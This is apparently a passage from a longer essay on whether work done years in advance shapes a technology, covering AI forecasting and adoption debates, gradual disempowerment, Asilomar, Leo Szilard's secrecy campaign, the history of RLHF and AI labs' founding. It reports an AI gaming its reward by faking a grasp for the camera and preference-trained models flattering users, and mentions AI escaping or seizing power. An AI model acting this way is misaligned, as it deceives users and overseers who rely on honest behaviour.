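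Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, points out that AI research could be automated soon without an intelligence explosion following. Whether one follows depends on how much each round of AI improvement adds to the next. Suppose AI's first contribution improves the next generation by 10 points. If each further round adds 80% as much as the one before, the total never exceeds 50 points. If each adds 120% as much, the total reaches about 260 points after ten rounds and keeps accelerating. Davidson now strongly expects earlier automation but has become only moderately more confident of an explosion, because too little computing power for experiments could still slow the later rounds.

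There is also evidence that AI is much weaker at research than the time horizons suggest. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to check and its performance on open-ended ones. They describe a test in which expert reviewers unambiguously rejected research papers written by AI agents.

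*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data on how AI performs on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. A 33-fold gap is only about five doublings, which would take 18 months at METR's pace. But Naam also found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. If this slower growth continues, it matters more than the size of the gap.

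*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports much later dates. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023, asking when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047, assuming science continued without major disruption. That was 13 years earlier than in a similar survey a year before. The milestone includes physical work, which may partly explain why the date is later than Lifland and colleagues' forecast. The researchers also answered three years before METR's report on Anthropic.

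### Adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that AI affects society only when people build it into products and change how they work, which takes decades. They therefore think the speed of research is the wrong thing to measure. Electric dynamos had little effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, since each new round of testing on real roads had to be safe. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

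Garfinkel made a similar point in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, his chapter in *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*. General-purpose technologies, which have uses across most of the economy, tend to spread gradually because early versions work poorly and people need time to develop the inventions and practices that make them useful. James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but in 1830 British industry still got about as much power from water as from steam.

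Narayanan and Kapoor also compare themselves to people at the dawn of the Industrial Revolution. They say it would have been useful then to think about how to prepare for an industrial world, but futile to predict electricity or computers. They are more hopeful about early preparation than Garfinkel was in his example of the Englishman, but they expect it to work only for the next stage of a technology.

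The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that self-improvement will begin within 2 to 10 years and produce systems so capable that these limits no longer apply. The two sides also disagree about where the danger comes from. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay treats AI's risks and benefits as coming mainly from its use in society, so slow adoption gives people time to respond. If a system could escape or seize power from inside the company that built it, slow adoption by hospitals and law firms wouldn't provide that time.

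### Slow but irreversible

Even if adoption is slow, people may not be able to reverse it. Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could permanently lose control without any sudden takeover. Governments and companies serve human interests partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. As AI replaces people in these roles, that dependence weakens, and votes and consumer choices may have less influence too. These losses can reinforce one another. For example, companies that no longer need workers can use their wealth to influence politics, and governments that no longer need taxes from wages have less reason to resist.

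People would still have property and votes, and AI might help them use both more effectively. Kulveit and colleagues think those protections could erode even if each AI system did what its designers intended. A company with a perfectly obedient AI might still replace its staff because its competitors had replaced theirs.

This is close to Garfinkel's account of the Neolithic Revolution, which was gradual and practically irreversible. Its irreversibility didn't in itself give foragers leverage. If competition drives the hand-off of control in the same way, someone working on AI today needs a way to change the competition, such as an agreement that the main competitors will keep. The case for trying is better than it was in the Neolithic because governments can now make and enforce treaties, but the slowness of the change doesn't provide leverage on its own.

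In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI could produce a century of technological progress in a few years, while human institutions would not speed up to match. If a century's events were compressed into a decade, the 13-day Cuban missile crisis would last about 31 hours. They expect a rapid series of hard-to-reverse decisions about new weapons, AI-enabled dictatorship, the resources of space and the moral status of digital minds.

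They agree that people should leave some of these problems to later decision-makers, who will have better AI to help them. The same reasoning led MacAskill to favour passing resources to better-informed successors. But it fails when a decision has to be made before that help is available, or when the people who control the best AI don't want to share power. Rules against using AI to seize a government, for instance, would have to be in force before anyone had a system that could do it.

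## Has work done years in advance changed the course of a technology?

In Lempel and colleagues' 2020 interview, Howie Lempel asked Garfinkel whether anyone had influenced a technology a decade or more before it was developed. Garfinkel had just explained why he was doubtful. If AI transforms the world within 20 years, it will probably resemble today's machine learning, which people can already study. If the big changes come much later, the technology and the institutions around it may look so different that people today, like the Greek with the electric eel, don't know what to aim for.

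But Garfinkel also thought people who start early may get to frame an issue. He suggested genetic engineering as a possible example, though he said he didn't know the case well. Lempel recalled that scientists had met in the 1970s to agree on some rules. He thought a few of the resulting norms had survived but didn't cover some experiments that many people now find dangerous.

### Asilomar

Recombinant DNA combines genetic material from different organisms. In 1972 Paul Berg's group at Stanford joined DNA from a cancer-causing virus to DNA from *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium. The group planned to put the result back into the bacterium, but Berg decided to stop after another scientist raised concerns. A year later, a new method made it much easier to combine DNA from any two organisms. In July 1974 a committee under Berg asked scientists to suspend certain experiments, and they all did.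 In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar, California, and agreed on safety rules that allowed most of the research to resume. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder, adopted guidelines based on those rules and required its grant holders to follow them.

Katja Grace studied the case for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the first organisations to work on risks from AI. She asked whether the scientists had prepared for dangers at least 15 years away, as people working on AI risk were trying to do. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) found little evidence that they had. They were worried about experiments they could already do and wanted to get on with. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told Grace that attendees spent little time on dangers five or more years off. MIRI would presumably have welcomed a successful precedent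 for its own work, which makes this finding more credible.

The dangers also turned out to be close to non-existent, and scientists still disagree about whether the participants should have known that. Grace wasn't sure that the precautions would have been enough if the dangers had been real. For example, if an organism escapes about once a month, procedures that halve the chance of an escape would halve the harm from one that causes stomach aches, but would delay the disaster by only about a month if the organism could destroy civilisation.

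The meeting did have lasting effects. Laboratories became more careful, which was necessary because biology was attracting scientists with no training in handling microbes. According to *Biosecurity Assessments for Emerging Transdisciplinary Biotechnologies*, the NIH guidelines are still the benchmark for biosafety. The scientists also kept control of their field. Michigan Public (2025) recounts that lawyers at the meeting had warned them that less sympathetic outsiders would step in if they didn't act, and Congress never regulated the technique. This effect was large and intended, but it's debatable whether it was good. Hurlbut (2025) argues in *Taking responsibility* that self-governance secured scientists' autonomy for a while but eventually made the public distrust them.

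Asilomar is better evidence for Garfinkel's point about framing. The organisers kept biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans off the agenda, so the meeting treated safety mainly as a matter of keeping organisms inside the laboratory. That framing lasted, even though, as *Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment* notes, much of biotechnology now involves organisms intended for release, such as genetically modified crops. The omissions also mattered because the Soviet Union had recently begun a secret biological weapons programme, and Cobb (2025) says in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* that members of the Soviet delegation at Asilomar were involved in it.

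The scientists were also nearly too late to frame the debate. A few weeks before the meeting, Berg discovered that two universities had quietly sought a patent on a key technique. Cobb thinks that if this had come out, the attempt at self-regulation would have looked like a way to get rich. He concludes that people should debate a technology before it becomes commercial.

One of Asilomar's most lasting effects was unplanned. In 1976 the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, learned that Harvard was planning a recombinant DNA laboratory in his crowded city. The city council halted such research for three months and appointed a board of residents, who recommended stricter rules than the NIH's. By 2024, ninety communities in the Boston area had their own rules. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler 2025) describes how biotechnology companies came to prefer places with rules, because they could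 build laboratories there without fearing a sudden public backlash. Rules meant to protect residents from university research thus helped a commercial industry grow, and the area now has the world's densest cluster of biotechnology companies.

### Leo Szilard and the atomic bomb

Time's *DOOMSDAY* compared the biologists' moratorium to an earlier case of scientists restraining themselves, in 1939, when a handful of physicists tried to keep atomic research out of German hands. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian who had fled Germany in 1933, instigated the attempt, and he did start early.

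Szilard realised that if a neutron could make an atom release two more neutrons, the process might repeat and release an enormous amount of energy. He applied for a patent in 1934, 11 years before the first atomic bomb, and had the British government keep it secret. The following year he proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. He predicted that people would consider action premature until it was too late.

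Leading British physicists weren't interested, and they had good reasons. Nobody had yet discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of an atom's nucleus, and the mechanisms Szilard had in mind wouldn't have worked. In Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, the historian of nuclear secrecy describes Szilard as half crank and half visionary. Wellerstein thinks Szilard filed the patent to attract official interest and funding, which it failed to do. Szilard wanted to fire neutrons at many different elements, starting with iridium, which is 15 places away from uranium in the periodic table. He was closer to the answer than the Greek with the eel, but he too lacked a concept he needed, in his case fission.

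Szilard was later glad that he hadn't pursued the chain reaction in Britain, according to Physics World's *Leo Szilard*, because his work might have led to Germany getting the bomb first. So even someone who foresaw nuclear weapons a decade ahead couldn't tell whether his own research would make the world safer.

Leo Szilard's early thinking did prepare him for the discovery of fission. When he heard about it in January 1939, he saw at once that it might be the reaction he had been looking for, and within weeks he was asking other physicists to stop publishing. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" when Szilard approached him, but agreed to go along with the majority. Physicists in Britain, Denmark and Washington promised to cooperate.

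That left Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris. The historian Spencer Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), shows how much their decision depended on small things. Szilard had written to Joliot in February that he might send a cable later. When no cable came for weeks, the French assumed he had dropped the idea. They then read a news release that wrongly implied an American group had already published their main result. The proposal also seemed to come from two refugees with little standing, and the French might have taken it more seriously from Fermi. They refused, and in April 1939 published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases. German scientists wrote to their government about uranium soon afterwards.

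Szilard kept trying, and had more success in 1940. Fermi had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which meant it could be used to build a reactor. Szilard asked him to keep this secret. Fermi lost his temper, but a senior colleague eventually persuaded him. German scientists later measured carbon's absorption incorrectly and switched to a rare form of hydrogen, which they could never get enough of. By the summer of 1940, American physicists were censoring all their fission research without government involvement. Weart thinks the secrecy over carbon might conceivably have changed the course of the war. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises another of Grace's case studies, concludes more cautiously that Szilard probably slowed the German project, but that this may not have mattered much because the project fell far behind for unrelated reasons.

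Wellerstein told Grace that the letter Szilard persuaded Albert Einstein to send to President Roosevelt in August 1939 made little difference to when America built the bomb, though popular accounts give it more credit. It led to a small committee, and he suspects that the government would soon have set up a similar one anyway. The real push came in 1941, when British scientists concluded that a bomb was feasible and convinced Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research.

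Wellerstein thinks Szilard's most important legacy was secrecy. An agreement among physicists had turned into military secrecy by 1943. The people who set up this secrecy expected it to be temporary, but it became permanent. Bush came to think that secrecy would lead to a dangerous arms race, and in 1945 he urged President Truman to pursue international control of atomic energy instead. He foresaw the arms race and had far better access to power than Szilard, but he couldn't prevent it.

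### Learning from human preferences

People began working on AI risk long before there was much AI to study. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the organisation that became MIRI in 2000, originally to speed up the development of AI. He then came to believe that AI could be extremely dangerous, and the organisation changed its aim. This is an unusually clear case of someone who recognised a technology's importance early but, by his own later judgement, was wrong to try to speed it up.

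In June 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They wanted to train systems to pursue goals that people can recognise but can't easily write down, and cited Bostrom's *Superintelligence* when explaining their concerns.

In one experiment, a simulated robot tries out movements, and a person watches two clips of it, each a second or two long, and picks the better one. A separate program, the reward model, learns to predict these choices by giving each clip a score. If the scores are A and B, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first clip is

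e^A / (e^A + e^B).

The chance is 50% if the scores are equal and 88% if the first is higher by 2. The robot then practises whatever the reward model scores highly, the person compares some new clips, and the cycle repeats. The researchers taught the robot to do a backflip with about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour.

OpenAI's researchers applied the method to language models in 2019. In March 2022 they reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and said it had trained it using the same methods, with slight changes. Other developers adopted versions of the method. Anthropic, for example, had an AI make many of the comparisons, using a written list of principles.

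The effect was therefore large, and it has lasted through several generations of models. But ChatGPT came only five years after the paper, half the decade Lempel asked about. Christiano was also working with the kind of machine learning that developers went on to use. A researcher working on the same problem in 1990 would probably have achieved much less.

It's harder to say whether the method made AI safer. Developers use it to make models follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. But it rewards what people approve of, which isn't always what they want. In its 2017 announcement, OpenAI described a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to be grasping it. Language models trained on people's preferences have a similar tendency to flatter their users. The researchers could foresee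 this weakness from the start, though not how many people it would affect.

They had more trouble foreseeing the commercial effects. The method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), made language models much easier to use, and the success of ChatGPT set off a rush of investment and competition. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Christiano still defended his work on it. He thought researchers needed to try the simple approach before they could make progress on harder problems. He also expected that people would soon have found other ways to make the models useful. If they hadn't, he argued, the models' abilities would have stayed hidden for longer, and progress would have been more abrupt once people noticed them. Critics replied that ChatGPT had brought in money and competitors sooner, leaving less time for safety research.

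Christiano argues that other researchers would soon have made chatbots useful without him. They might also have developed this safety method, since companies had a strong commercial reason to want it. If so, his work did less harm by speeding things up, but he probably also deserves less credit for the safety benefits.

### The companies

Concern about AI risk also helped create the companies that now lead the field. DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel, one of their first investors, through a conference that Yudkowsky's organisation ran. In February 2015 Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That May he told Elon Musk, in an email that later came out in a lawsuit, that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do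 it first". They announced OpenAI in December. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave it $30 million, largely to gain some influence over its approach to safety.

Several senior staff left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, saying they wanted to put safety first. Two of them, Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, had co-written the 2017 paper on human preferences. Jaan Tallinn, who had funded work on AI risk for years, led the company's first big round of investment.

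This is probably the largest effect that early concern about AI has had. Its supporters can argue that someone would have built advanced AI anyway, and that it's better if the people in charge take the danger seriously. These companies employ many of the researchers who work on safety, and they have published methods that their competitors can use.

The case against early work is that people who feared a race to build AI added competitors to it. Anthropic had a version of its chatbot Claude in 2022 but held it back, partly to avoid speeding up the competition. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude the following March. A cautious company couldn't delay the technology for long by holding back its own product. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had been "critical in the decision to start openai" and had perhaps done more than anyone to accelerate AI. Yudkowsky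 had already said that the launch of OpenAI badly damaged humanity's chances of survival.

At least some people foresaw this. Within days of OpenAI's announcement, the blogger Scott Alexander argued that making powerful AI available to everyone could be disastrous if it was hard to control. The founders had heard the objection and disagreed with it. People could describe the problem in advance, as nobody could have in 1780, but that didn't settle which side was right.

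It is still unclear whether this work has reduced the risk of a catastrophe overall. Suppose the risk would have been 3% without it. If better safety methods reduced that risk by a fifth and extra competition raised it by a fifth, the risk would be 3% × 0.8 × 1.2 = 2.88%, a slight improvement. If competition raised it by 30% instead, it would be 3.12%, and the work would have done harm overall. Nobody can measure these effects accurately enough to tell which case is closer to the truth.

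Early attempts to restrain competition had much less effect. In January 2017 more than 100 researchers and other prominent figures met at Asilomar, a site chosen to recall the biologists' 1975 meeting, and drew up 23 principles for AI. According to *Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AI*, 1,797 AI and robotics researchers signed them. One principle was that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. But companies could ignore the principles without penalty, whereas biologists had to follow their rules to keep NIH funding.

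### Efforts that led nowhere

These cases probably make early work look more effective than it usually is. Grace chose Asilomar and Szilard because people already cited them as successes. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* looked for times when private actors restrained a technology largely without government involvement. It found only six that seemed at all like AI, and these two were among them. Such efforts were more likely when the risks were salient, the field was small and the government looked ready to step in. AI in 2017 was still a fairly small field, but most people didn't find its risks salient and few governments were threatening to regulate it.

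Grace also asked Wellerstein whether he knew of anyone else who had predicted a problem many years ahead and done something useful about it. He said that at the end of the Second World War, many people expected nuclear-armed rockets, and some knew that a hydrogen bomb might be possible, but they did little about either except invest in the technology.

Work on AI risk has also had dead ends, but most are hard to find because few people announce them. Someone who spent 2005 designing safeguards for a kind of AI that nobody built would usually have moved on without saying so. MIRI is an exception. It started a new research programme in 2017, kept most of the results private, and announced in 2020 that the programme had largely failed.

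Some successes are missing from the record as well. If a researcher talked a colleague out of a dangerous design in 2016, there was no accident for anyone to write about. But the people most likely to know about such cases are those who did the work, and they have a reason to think it mattered.
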